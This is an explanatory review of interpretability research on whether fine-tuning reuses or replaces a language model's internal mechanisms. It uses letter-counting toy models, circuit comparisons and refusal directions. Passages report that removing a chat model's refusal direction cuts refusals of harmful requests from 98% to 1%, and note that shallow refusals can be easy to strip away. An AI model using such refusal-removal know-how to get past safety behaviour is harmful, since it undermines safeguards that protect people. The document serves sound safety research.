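# Predicting before training whether fine-tuning will reuse or replace a mechanism

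## What is being forecast, and what would count as a correct forecast

A language model is a neural network that learns, from a very large body of text, to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers call this first stage pretraining, and they rarely release the resulting model as it is. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of chosen examples until it holds a conversation, refuses dangerous requests or fills in a company's forms.

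A fine-tuned model's answers can show that its behaviour has changed, but finding out what happened to the computation behind them takes much more work. The model may produce the new behaviour with mechanisms it already had, now used more, less or for something else, or training may have built new ones. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026), a study of a shortcut in a text encoder, cites earlier work reporting that fine-tuning strengthened an existing circuit, added a thin wrapper around capabilities that stayed in place, or bypassed a capability without deleting it.

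Researchers usually reach such findings by analyzing a model's internals after training. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) point out in *Beyond Static Interpretability* that interpretability can examine only what is already in the weights, while anyone planning a training run wants to know what the weights will contain afterward. Can anyone tell beforehand whether fine-tuning will reuse a mechanism or replace it? The answer matters for safety, among other things, because a shallow refusal behavior that leaves a dangerous capability intact may be easy to remove.

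### The parts of a model and the tools for reading them

"Base model" here means the model just before the fine-tuning in question. If a company fine-tunes a finished chat model on its own documents, the chat model is the base model.

In full fine-tuning, every weight (the adjustable numbers in the network) can change. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to some of them. A weight matrix W becomes W + BA, where B is tall and narrow, A is short and wide, and the small dimension they share is the rank. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 8, LoRA trains about 65,000 numbers, while full fine-tuning would train nearly 17 million.

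Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a long list of numbers for each token and passes it through a stack of layers. Attention heads carry information from one token's position to another's, and MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons) transform the information at each position. Each of these components reads the list and adds its output to it. The numbers computed along the way are called activations. They depend on the input, whereas the weights change only when the model is trained.

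A feature is a pattern in the activations that stands for something. For example, a model may extract the features "animal", "pet" and "has four legs" from the word "dog" (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024, *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*). A circuit is the subset of components and connections responsible for a given behaviour. The best-known circuit uses two attention heads to continue repeated text. One head records which token followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and the other uses that information to predict the same token again. The mechanism of a behaviour is the whole internal computation that produces it, and a circuit is one way of describing that computation.

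Researchers use activation patching to find out whether a component affects a model's answer. They run the model on two prompts with different answers, copy the component's activation from the first run into the second, and check whether the second run's answer changes to the first's.

Other tools work on activations directly. A probe is a small classifier that learns to read a feature from them, for instance whether a sentence is in French. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, warn that a successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it, and that a failed probe does not show that the information is missing. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers v that someone adds to the activations h while the model runs, so that h becomes h + αv, with α setting the strength. A common way to make one is to take the average activation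 when the model refuses a request and subtract the average when it complies. Adding the result pushes the model towards refusing, with no change to the weights. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. People can name what many of the entries mean, which makes it possible to compare a model's features before and after training.

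### A model that counts letters

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, compiled a short program directly into a transformer's weights to make a model that counts how often the letter *a* occurs in a string. The program marks every position that holds an *a*, counts the marked positions and outputs the total. Given *c a b b a b*, it outputs 2.

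Now someone fine-tunes this model to count *b*s. Every training string is designed to have exactly one more *b* than *a*s. The model can then learn to give the correct answer in at least three ways.

Under reuse, the behaviour still runs mainly through components and features that did related work in the base model. Here the marking step switches from *a* to *b*, and the old counting and writing steps stay the same. A wrapper is a small learned change that alters the output of an old capability but leaves the capability in place. Here the model still counts *a*, and a late component adds 1. Under replacement, the behaviour runs mainly through components or features that did not do this work before. Here other heads and MLPs have learned to mark and count *b*, and the answer no longer depends on the old counter.

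| | Where the answer comes from | Answer for *c a b b a b* | Answer for *b b a b b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse | The old counter, now marking *b* | 3 | 4 |
| Wrapper | The old counter, still marking *a*, plus 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Replacement | A new counter in other components | 3 | 4 |

All three models score 100% on any test set built like the training data. A string such as *b b a b b* breaks the planted coincidence and so distinguishes the wrapper from the other two. No string can separate reuse from replacement, because those two models compute the same function. Telling them apart requires disabling the old counting step in each model and checking whether the model can still count *b*.

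Trained networks with the same test score can also have different mechanisms, and a network's mechanism can change during training without affecting its score. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, trained 30 small recurrent networks to track whether a running total is odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. The smallest set of hidden units that carried the answer had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. They also followed a language model through the second half of its training and found that its circuit grew from two attention heads to three and then shrank back to two, while accuracy stayed the same.

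Reuse and replacement are the ends of a scale, and the wrapper lies near the reuse end because the old counter still does most of the counting. *TuCo* (2025) treats the model's final internal state as the input plus two sums, one over the circuits that pretraining left behind and one over the circuits that fine-tuning added. The added circuits contribute very little under a wrapper and nearly everything under replacement. *TuCo* estimates their contribution by taking what the fine-tuned model computes at each layer and subtracting what the base model would have computed there. This difference is easy to measure, but it cannot place a model on the scale by itself, because an old marking step that now detects *b* shows up in it just as a brand-new step would.

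One case of reuse in a working language model involves the habit of giving up a correct answer when the user says "I think the answer is B". Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, traced much of this habit in multiple-choice tests to a few attention heads. They used LoRA to fine-tune a pretrained Llama model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained such a hint. In chat format, the model then gave up correct answers about as often as one trained on 939,000 examples. Resetting eight heads, which they had identified in a different fine-tuned version of the same model, undid 54% to 73% of the switched answers, while resetting random heads undid at most 3%. Their evidence suggests that pretraining had already formed these heads and that the 200 examples led the model to use them in a new setting. Resetting the heads did not undo every switch, so calling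 this reuse depends on the word "mainly" in the definition.

### Four things a forecast can be about

People who speak of predicting the result of fine-tuning may have any of four different things in mind.

The most common forecast is of final performance, for example, that the model will count *b* correctly 97% of the time. In *TuneAhead*, Luo, Long and colleagues (2026) train a predictor to estimate a planned run's score from statistics of its dataset and signals from a short trial run. They tested it on more than 1,300 fine-tuning runs of one 7-billion-parameter model. *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction* (2026) compares predictors that use only the data, only the early part of training, or both. All these predictors forecast the final outcome, and they can save a good deal of computing. They would give the same correct forecast for all three letter-counters.

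A forecast may instead concern behaviour on new inputs, for example that the model will go wrong on strings where the *b*s do not outnumber the *a*s by one. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026), a language model reads a dataset and lists the changes that training on it would most likely cause, including changes on prompts unrelated to the data. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) studies models that become broadly harmful after training on narrow data. It examines how well a model's internal representations of prompts before that training predict its alignment scores afterwards. This evidence comes from inside the model, but the forecast is still about behaviour. A behavioural forecast can hint at mechanism, since a model that answers 2 to *b b a b b* probably has a wrapper. An answer of 4, however, gives no evidence about whether the old counter is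 in use.

Some forecasts name the components or features that will change, or that will matter after training. For example, one could forecast that the marking step will move from *a* to *b* and the counting step will stay as it is. To attempt this kind of forecast, Chen and colleagues rank a model's components by their expected importance after fine-tuning, then compare the top 50 with the top 50 in the fully fine-tuned model. They knew of no earlier work that predicted interpretability results.

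One can also forecast whether the old mechanism will survive, for example that the machinery for counting *a* will still be there after the model is trained to count *b*. Jain and colleagues give several ways to check this. One can probe for the old count, prune a few neurons and see whether the old skill returns, or retrain the model on its original task, which they call reverse fine-tuning, and measure how quickly the skill recovers.

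Whether fine-tuning reuses a mechanism is a separate question from whether the old capability survives. If fine-tuning changes the marking step from *a* to *b*, the model has reused its counter but may have lost the ability to count *a*. If fine-tuning builds a second counter elsewhere, the first may remain intact but unused. A forecast that the model will reuse its mechanism therefore doesn't specify whether the old capability will remain.

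Forecasts about components or about survival are forecasts of mechanism. Most published predictors forecast performance or behaviour instead, and greater accuracy would not make them forecasts of mechanism.

### When a forecast of mechanism counts as correct

To count as validated, a forecast of mechanism must be fixed before the full training run and use nothing taken from the finished model. It must be scored against a measured mechanism, on tasks that were not used to develop the method, and it must do better than both chance and always predicting reuse.

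Fixing the forecast early means writing down, before the full run, what would prove it wrong. A short trial run beforehand is allowed. Interpretability researchers have begun to do this for existing models. He and colleagues registered 223 claims about circuits in language models and the number of interventions each should need, then confirmed 220 of the claims. Gupta and colleagues set pass-or-fail rules for an experiment that exchanged attention patterns between two versions of a model, and reported which rules the results failed to meet. One rule required the exchange in six chosen layers to shift behaviour more than twice as much as any exchange in control layers. The results at first failed this rule in one of the two model families because some of the randomly drawn control layers contained an important head of the circuit under study, a problem that a rule written after the fact could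 easily have hidden.

It is easy to break the ban on using the finished model by accident. A forecaster who tries several layers or thresholds and keeps the one that best matches the fine-tuned model has fitted the method to the result it was supposed to predict. The method may still be good, but only a test on a new task can show that.

Measuring the mechanism is the hardest part, because the tools can show a change where none has happened. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five language models, varying only how common the tokens in the prompts were. The circuits looked different, but they worked about as well on each other's prompts, and in all but the smallest model a shared core recovered at least 99% of their performance. A fine-tuned model whose circuit diagram has changed may therefore be doing the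 same computation as before, so scoring a forecast fairly requires testing whether the old circuit still works in the new model. Sparse autoencoders have a similar weakness. Barez and colleagues note that fine-tuning can rotate the direction that represents a feature, and that current methods cannot tell a rotated feature from a new one. Features that seem to exist only in the fine-tuned model are therefore hypotheses until tested.

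The opposite error is to treat several tasks as one. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task across three models, and found that a circuit for one variant often failed on the other. Fine-tuning could well reuse a mechanism for some inputs and replace it for the rest. A single label for the whole task would then be neither right nor wrong, so it is better to score the forecast on each group of inputs separately, or on the share of the behaviour that the old components produce.

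A forecast's score should be compared with that of a simple baseline. If nine in ten fine-tuning runs reuse an existing mechanism, always predicting reuse is right 90% of the time but cannot identify the runs that replace it. A diagnostic with the same accuracy adds information only if it correctly predicts some of the replacements, and a study with no replacements cannot test whether it does. For forecasts about components, the equivalent baseline is to predict that the components that matter in the base model will also matter after fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues include a baseline of this kind, alongside a random one.

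Circuits for different tasks can overlap substantially within one model, so a researcher who finds half of the old circuit after fine-tuning could mistake ordinary overlap for reuse. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) measured this overlap by dividing the number of components that two circuits share by the number that appear in either. With one standard method of finding circuits, the average for two different tasks was 0.56. When they applied two methods to the same task, the overlap was only 0.23. At the level of single neurons, they found overlap only between closely related tasks. A claim of reuse should therefore be compared with the overlap between unrelated tasks, found with the same method and at the same level of detail.

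## Comparisons of language models before and after fine-tuning

The results of earlier fine-tuning runs can give a baseline prediction for a model we know nothing else about. If most of those runs reused old mechanisms, the baseline prediction is reuse. Several groups have examined the mechanisms inside real language models before and after fine-tuning, and their results conflict. Some found that the model still used the old circuit, while others found that the important components changed even on tasks the model could already do.

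### The same heads doing the same job

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) studied how a model tracks which object is in which box. Each prompt placed seven objects in seven labelled boxes and then asked for the contents of one. Llama-7B answered correctly 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. Two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic, one with LoRA and one with full fine-tuning, scored 82%, although their training data was unrelated to boxes. A third version, Vicuna, fine-tuned on user conversations, scored 67%.

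Llama-7B used 72 attention heads for the task, in four groups. One group appears to gather information about the sentence that first mentioned the box. Two more pass along the position of the right object, and the last group attends to that position and retrieves the object's name. Prakash and colleagues then tested the same heads in the fine-tuned models by replacing the output of every other head with its average. The 72 heads recovered 97% of Vicuna's accuracy and 88% to 89% of the arithmetic models' accuracy, while random sets of the same size scored almost nothing. In the arithmetic models, the 72 heads were more accurate than the whole of Llama-7B, so training had evidently improved the old circuit.

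To find out which step had improved, they ran both models on the same prompt and patched a head's output from the fine-tuned model into the base model. Patching only the heads that fetch the object's name raised Llama-7B to the accuracy of the fine-tuned models. This is evidence for reuse, because the base model could not have used those outputs unless both models encoded the information in much the same way.

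However, when they searched for the circuit from scratch in the two arithmetic models, they found 175 heads, including nearly all of the original 72. The extra heads did the same jobs as the old ones. Someone could therefore have correctly predicted that the models would use the same method more effectively, but still have missed about a hundred heads by assuming the circuit would consist of the original 72.

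Work on reasoning models shows a similar mixture. These models often backtrack, meaning that they stop and reconsider an earlier step. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) describes a steering vector built only from the base model's activations at positions shortly before a backtracking step. Adding the vector makes the reasoning model backtrack but has no such effect on the base model. The base model therefore already had a relevant feature, which fine-tuning connected to a behaviour, though the part of the model that acts on the feature may be new. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) focuses instead on attention heads that emerge in reasoning models during post-training.

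### Circuits that shift during training

Some developers first locate the components that matter for a task (its circuit) and then train only those, hoping to leave the model's other abilities unchanged. This method assumes that the components that matter before training will still matter later. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, tested that assumption on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, using 15 datasets. In most runs they trained the model on one task while holding its behaviour steady on another, usually a set of science questions, and extracted the circuit repeatedly over ten passes through the data.

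Their components are single weight matrices, and an edge is a connection between two of them. The effect of an edge, I(e), is how much the model's output changes when they patch that edge. Circuit Distance adds up the changes in these effects:

Circuit Distance = Σ |I_before(e) − I_after(e)|, summed over all edges e

They then divide the sum by the largest range of effects they observed, so that tasks with different output scales can be compared. Circuit Stability concerns a single model. They draw two random fifths of a task's data, rank all edges by their effect on each, and correlate the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means both samples give the same ranking.

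The figures below are for Mistral-7B. The first three tasks used only examples that the model already answered correctly. Its initial accuracy on the last three was below 40%.

| Task | Distance, attention (×10⁻⁵) | Distance, MLP (×10⁻⁵) | Stability, attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing "he" or "she" | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Sentiment of a sentence | 1.05 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Resolving an ambiguous reference | 1.06 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
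| True/false logic | 1.35 | 1.11 | 0.50 |
| Arithmetic | 1.67 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| Grammatical agreement | 1.89 | 0.98 | 0.53 |

Attention components shifted more than MLP components on five of the six tasks. The exception was choosing between "he" and "she", one of the three tasks the model had already mastered. Components shifted less on tasks that depend on stored facts than on tasks such as continuing a repeated pattern. Holding more tasks steady at once increased the shift in attention, from 1.43 with no such tasks to 1.85 with ten, while increasing the dataset from 500 examples to 100,000 made almost no difference. A forecaster could know all of these factors before training, but the study only describes the patterns and does not use them to predict a new run.

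*Navigating by Old Maps* gives no Circuit Distance between two extractions from the same unchanged model, so it is unclear how much of each reported distance reflects a change in the circuit. The stability column suggests that this baseline could be large. On arithmetic, edge rankings from two samples of data on one model correlated at only 0.45. The three tasks with the largest attention distances also had the lowest stability. The paper interprets low stability as a sign that the model has not yet settled on a mechanism, but it could also be measurement noise, in which case part of the distance is noise too.

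The training experiment does not have this weakness, since it measures accuracy. For arithmetic, Chen, Chen and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with two restricted runs, one that trained only the 800 components of the base model's circuit and one that trained 800 random components with the same mix of attention and MLP. Both restricted runs beat full fine-tuning, but training the circuit did no better than training the random components. When they varied the number of trained components from 500 to 4,000, final accuracy stayed between 0.71 and 0.76 for the circuit and between 0.72 and 0.75 for random components.

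Their explanation is that many of the components that matter after training did not matter before it. Tuning only the old circuit freezes these components, so it is no better than tuning an arbitrary set. The advantage over full fine-tuning would then come from having fewer weights to adjust. When they instead trained only the circuit found in an already fine-tuned model, accuracy rose clearly on both the arithmetic and the task they were holding steady. So the choice of components did matter, and the base model's circuit was a poor choice. This counts against the possibility that almost any 800 components are enough to learn arithmetic, in which case equal scores would be weak evidence of where the mechanism would have gone. However, finding the better circuit this way requires running the full training first. In a follow-up, *Beyond Static Interpretability*, Chen and colleagues try to predict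 the later circuit from the base model.

Circuit Distance at least counts only changes that affect the output. Looking for the parts of a model that changed most would be worse, because a part can change a great deal without contributing much to the task. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fully fine-tuned four models on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. They found that how much a layer's attention patterns changed was largely unrelated to how many of the important components it held.

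### One training run, several outcomes

Most studies so far have either followed one kind of behaviour or reached a single overall conclusion. Two others used the same method on several behaviours in the same pair of models and found that only some mechanisms carried over.

*Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) examines an unusually drastic form of further training, which converts an autoregressive model into a masked diffusion model. An autoregressive model writes from left to right, using only the text so far. A masked diffusion model starts with blanks and fills them in over several rounds, using the text on both sides. The paper compares Qwen2.5-7B with its converted version, Dream, and LLaMA-2-7B with its converted version, DiffuLLaMA.

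Two of their tasks need only the earlier text: naming the person who receives something in a short story, and giving a year later than one in the prompt. The other two need the whole sequence. In Countdown, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, and in infilling it must supply a missing phrase in the middle of a text. They kept each model's 1,000 highest-scoring edges. They measured overlap with the same ratio as Li and Subramani, and depth as the average layer, weighted by how much each layer contributed.

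| Task | Overlap, Qwen/Dream | Overlap, LLaMA/DiffuLLaMA | Depth, Qwen/Dream | Depth, LLaMA/DiffuLLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the recipient | 0.19 | 0.09 | 17.5 → 20.4 | 18.2 → 19.8 |
| Later year | 0.29 | 0.05 | 18.7 → 14.4 | 17.3 → 11.7 |
| Countdown | 0.01 | 0.03 | 16.5 → 4.8 | 17.1 → 5.3 |
| Infilling | 0.23 | 0.02 | 13.7 → 3.8 | 13.1 → 3.9 |

In both families, the two kinds of task differ in which layers do the computation after fine-tuning. On Countdown and infilling, it moved to the first few layers. Overlap is a less reliable way to tell the tasks apart, since for Qwen and Dream it is higher on infilling than on naming the recipient. Models can also reuse much of a mechanism despite a low overlap. When Kong and colleagues disabled the edges that both models shared on the recipient task, accuracy fell to 28%, but it stayed at 92% when they disabled the same number of unshared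 edges.

They also had a numerical rule for sorting the tasks. It takes a diffusion model's uncertainty about a token given only the earlier text and subtracts its uncertainty given the text on both sides. If the difference is positive, the later text helps, and the task belongs with Countdown and infilling. They first computed this with Dream, one of the converted models, but LLaDA, a diffusion model from outside both pairs, sorted the four tasks the same way. So someone could have used the rule before the conversion to predict which tasks would move to early layers, though four tasks are a weak test of it.

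*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies what changes when a pretrained model is turned into a chat model, mainly in the Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B families. It tracks factual knowledge, the internal representation of whether a statement is true, refusal, and confidence.

Du and colleagues found that fine-tuning barely changed where Llama models store facts. They patched activations between true and false statements to find which layers and words carried the relevant knowledge. Across seven datasets, the resulting maps for the base and chat models correlated at 0.98 or higher. Activations from the base model also worked when patched into the chat model, but the reverse often failed, so the chat model had kept the old way of representing facts and added something to it. Fine-tuning preserved the direction that separates true from false statements, too. A probe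 trained on the base model classified the chat model's activations about as accurately as a probe trained on the chat model itself.

Du and colleagues got a different result for refusal. The chat model refused 98% of harmful requests. Removing its own refusal direction from its activations lowered that to 1%, while removing the base model's direction lowered it only to 95%. Adding the base model's direction made the chat model refuse 8% of harmless requests, compared with 100% for its own. Yet in a model that had been through only the first stage of post-training, adding the base model's direction caused refusals on 85% of harmless requests. This suggests that part of the base model's refusal mechanism still worked partway through post-training and had mostly stopped working by the end, though the two models also differ in developer and training data.

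Chat models assign different probabilities to their answers than base models do, and the reason remained unexplained. One possible cause was a set of "entropy neurons", which make the output more or less certain without changing which token ranks first. These neurons were largely the same before and after training, so something else must cause the difference, and their similarity is not enough to count this as another case of reuse.

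### How much a circuit varies when the model does not

Some of the difference measured between two models would also appear between two measurements of the same model. Li and Subramani show how large this variation can be. Besides comparing circuits across tasks, they extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples per task, in five models and on six tasks, and measured how much these circuits had in common.

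How much the circuits for different examples overlapped depended on the size of the components. When the components were whole attention heads and MLP blocks, those that appeared in at least half of the examples made up 89% of a typical example's circuit. When they were single neurons, the figure was 4%, so even a complete list of the neurons that recur across a task would miss most of the circuit for a typical prompt.

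Forecasting whole components looks much easier, but component circuits seem to be barely specific to their tasks. Disabling a task's own component circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's circuit, compared with 29 points for neuron circuits. A forecaster could therefore score well on components by naming the MLP blocks that nearly every task uses, without having learned anything about the task itself.

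Li and Subramani do not discuss forecasts, but their results imply a ceiling on how well one can score. Suppose that two measurements of the same model's circuit overlap by r on average. A forecaster whose list was as good as a second measurement would then also score about r, and no method could be expected to do much better. The forecast's score s should be judged against this ceiling and against the score b of a simple baseline:

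adjusted score = (s − b) / (r − b)

An adjusted score of 0 means the forecast is no better than the baseline, and 1 means it is as good as measuring again. If the forecast and the measurement use different methods, even a perfect forecast can score no better than the baseline. Li and Subramani's two methods of finding circuits agreed so poorly on the same task that a perfect forecast made with one and scored with the other would look worse than an unrelated task's circuit does under a single method. The forecast and the measurement therefore have to use the same method, and the researcher has to repeat the measurement on an unchanged model to learn r.

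Hardly any before-and-after study includes such a repeat. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) comes close. It studies anchoring, where a number in the prompt pulls the model's answer towards it. Base and instruction-tuned models shared many of their top 5% of edges, and switching between low and high anchors within one model changed those edges nearly as much as instruction tuning did. The mix of prompts also matters. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) sorts the circuits for individual prompts into distinct families within a single model, so the circuit will seem to have changed if the prompts used after training contain a different mix of these families.

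Testing whether a circuit still works under new conditions is safer than measuring overlap. Makou and colleagues checked that such a test can detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to follow either of two rules, copying from the prompt or answering from memory, and confirmed that the rules used different components. As expected, the test found that the circuits were not interchangeable.

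In the same paper, testing a circuit with every outgoing connection of its components, instead of only its selected edges, raised its apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Prakash and colleagues used a similarly generous test, keeping all the connections of their 72 heads and every MLP in the model. Their figures of 88% to 97% may therefore be too high, although random heads scored near zero, so the test does not pass every set of heads.

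### Why the studies disagree

The entity tracking study and *Navigating by Old Maps* conflict mostly because they describe circuits at different levels, so both can be right about what they measured. Prakash and colleagues asked whether heads played the same roles as before. Circuit Distance measures only how much the effects of edges changed, so very different changes can produce the same distance. Suppose that two edges have effects of 0.4 and 0.1. If training doubles both, to 0.8 and 0.2, the distance before scaling is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. If training instead weakens the first to 0.15 and raises the second to 0.35, the distance is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. In the first case the old circuit has grown stronger, while in the second most of the effect has shifted to the edge that used to be weaker. The circuit that grew from 72 heads to 175 while doing the same job would probably also show a large Circuit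 Distance.

The two studies also trained their models differently. The arithmetic models in the entity-tracking study improved at a task that was never in their training data, while most runs in *Navigating by Old Maps* trained directly on the task and held another task steady. The second approach should cause more rearrangement, but this difference can only be part of the explanation, because attention components shifted considerably even when no other task was held steady.

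The effect of fine-tuning also differs between tasks. Kong and colleagues used one method on one pair of models and found that Countdown moved to early layers while the recipient task did not. Du and colleagues found that truthfulness carried over and refusal mostly did not. Neither difference can come from a change of method or model, so these results are the best evidence that there are real differences between tasks to predict.

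The choice of cutoff affects the numbers more than the direction of the findings. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) keeps the edges that score above the 95th percentile and reports that most added and deleted edges lie in the middle layers. With this rule, an edge that rises from just below the cutoff to just above it counts as new, even though it has hardly changed. Kong and colleagues checked for this by varying their cutoff from 50 edges to 1,000. The individual edges and the overlap scores changed, but Countdown and infilling moved to earlier layers every time. Forecasts about depth, or about the role a group of components plays, are therefore probably safer to score than forecasts that name edges.

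### What base rate follows

Reuse is the more common finding in these studies, if a behaviour counts as reused when its old features or components still produce much of it. This is true of entity tracking, stored facts, truthfulness, the feature behind backtracking, and naming the recipient in the converted models. The clearest exceptions are Countdown, infilling and refusal in the finished chat model. The runs in *Navigating by Old Maps* cannot be classified, because nobody tested whether the components that gained importance had taken on the old roles.

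These results do not give a reliable percentage for how often fine-tuning reuses a mechanism, because the researchers did not choose their tasks at random and their methods are biased towards finding reuse. Finding a circuit in the base model requires a task that the model can already do at least some of the time. Kong and colleagues, for instance, compared circuits only on prompts that both models answered correctly. For Countdown, that was about a fifth of the prompts, even though the conversion from Qwen to Dream had doubled accuracy from 24% to 48%. This excluded the prompts that only the new model could solve, where a new mechanism would be most likely.

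The base rate of reuse is therefore highest on tasks the base model can already do, and close to unknown on tasks it cannot. Always predicting reuse will be hard to beat on familiar tasks like tracking objects or recalling facts. A diagnostic could be useful on tasks like Countdown, where that prediction fails, or for identifying refusal as the exception among several behaviours in the same training run.

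## Experiments on models whose mechanisms are known

Researchers who study real language models have to estimate the mechanism both before and after fine-tuning, and either estimate can be wrong. For example, Li and Subramani found a task on which disabling random components of a 1-billion-parameter model hurt performance as much as disabling a circuit of the same size. Researchers can get around this problem by building a small model with a chosen mechanism, fine-tuning it and checking what happens to that mechanism. They can also choose the pretraining data and change one condition at a time.

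### Two ways to build a known mechanism

A researcher can write a mechanism directly into a model's weights. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns short programs into transformers. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations match what a transformer can do. Some operations change the value at each position separately, and the compiler turns these into MLPs. Others choose which positions to read from and average the values there, and these become attention heads.

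The compiler first represents the program as a graph of operations and works out every value each variable could take. It then builds an MLP or attention head for each operation and places these in layers so that each one runs after the operations it depends on. Every variable gets its own dimensions in the activations. One example program computes what fraction of the tokens so far are *x*. The compiled model has 14 numbers at each position. Twelve describe the input, one marks whether the current token is an *x*, and one holds the running fraction. An MLP computes the *x* marker, and an attention head averages it over the positions so far.

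Compiled weights are very different from trained ones because most of them are zero. The alternative is to train a small model in the usual way on strings generated by a formal grammar, which is a set of rules for producing strings. The researcher then knows exactly what the model had to learn, but not where the model stores it. *Physics of Language Models* (2023) reports that GPT-style models trained this way learned the rules, that their activations captured the structure of the grammar, and that their attention patterns resembled a standard parsing algorithm.

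### Teaching a letter counter a new letter

Jain and colleagues ran their 2023 experiments on both kinds of model. Their grammar-trained model had about 3 million parameters. Each training string began with a token for the task and a token for a letter, followed by text from the grammar and the answer. One of the five task types was counting how often the letter occurred in the last 40 positions.

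Three models were pretrained to count letters, each with different probabilities that a training example would require counting *a*, *b* or *c*. These probabilities, called the sampling prior, were 0.999, 0.001 and 0 for the first model, 0.9, 0.1 and 0 for the second, and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for the third. After 200,000 steps, all three models counted *a* almost perfectly. The first model counted *b* correctly 27% of the time, while the other two did so 99.9% of the time.

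Next they fine-tuned each model for 10,000 steps to count only *b*. They planted the coincidence described earlier, exactly one more *b* than *a*s, in 0%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the training strings. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, was either a tenth or a hundredth of the average pretraining rate. The table shows results at the higher rate, on test strings without the coincidence. Each cell gives the percentage accuracy at counting *b*, then at counting *a*.

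| Prior for *b* | Before fine-tuning | 0% planted | 50% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 27 / 100 | 100 / 10 | 98 / 12 | 86 / 7 | 0 / 18 |
| 0.1 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 85 | 100 / 67 | 99 / 35 | 4 / 14 |
| 0.3 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 98 | 100 / 94 | 100 / 87 | 20 / 41 |

When every training string contained the coincidence, all three models scored 100% on test strings that also had it and failed on the rest, even the two models that could count *b* before fine-tuning. At the lower learning rate, these two kept more of their ability, scoring 31% and 74% on test strings without the coincidence. Jain and colleagues conclude that a model with a relevant ability will use it and avoid the shortcut, but their results support this only when some training strings lack the coincidence.

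The compiled model starts with an exact counter for *a* and no counter for *b*. Jain and colleagues had to add a little random noise to its weights before fine-tuning, because so many zero weights made training unstable. The next table gives the model's accuracy at counting *b*, again on strings without the coincidence.

| Learning rate | 0% planted | 50% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
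| 0.1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 96 | 97 | 39 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 27 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.0001 | 29 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

At a rate of 0.001, the model trained entirely on planted strings got 94% of planted test strings right and 2% of the others. A model that still counted *a* and added 1 would behave this way.

### Looking for the old counter

Jain and colleagues looked for the old counter inside the fine-tuned models in several ways, including pruning, which sets parts of the network to zero. They scored each neuron by multiplying its weights by the gradient of the loss on the old task, then removed those with the highest scores. In models that had rarely seen *b* in pretraining and had learned the shortcut at a low learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count *a* and lowered accuracy on *b*. In the compiled model, removing a single weight raised accuracy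 on *a* by more than 60%.

They used the correct answers to the old task to choose which neurons to delete, so the method amounts to a small amount of training. But deleting a dozen neurons is very unlikely to create a counter from scratch. The simpler explanation is that the counter was still running and the deleted neurons had been altering its output, as a wrapper would.

Their probing results are consistent with this. They trained a linear probe on the output of each of the six layers, and in most conditions the probes predicted the number of *a*s about as accurately as in the base model. Accuracy dropped only when the higher of the two learning rates was combined with a low prior for *b*.

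Their third method was reverse fine-tuning, or retraining on the original task. If the old ability returns much faster than a comparable model can learn it, some of the old mechanism must have survived. But a model that had moved its counter from *a* to *b* might also relearn *a* quickly, since it would only have to move the counter back. Jain and colleagues therefore used as their control a model that had first learned to count *b* and then trained on *a*. Any advantage over this control must come from something specific to *a*.

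The control needed about 4,500 steps to reach perfect accuracy, and only managed it at the higher learning rate. Models with a medium or high prior for *b* recovered in 100 to 1,000 steps. With a low prior, recovery took about 3,000. One way to compare these is the share of training steps saved:

saving = 1 − (steps to recover) / (steps for the control)

The saving is 78% to 98% for the models that knew *b* well, but only 33% for the one that did not. The evidence of survival is therefore weakest for the base model that had the least to reuse, where replacement also seems most likely.

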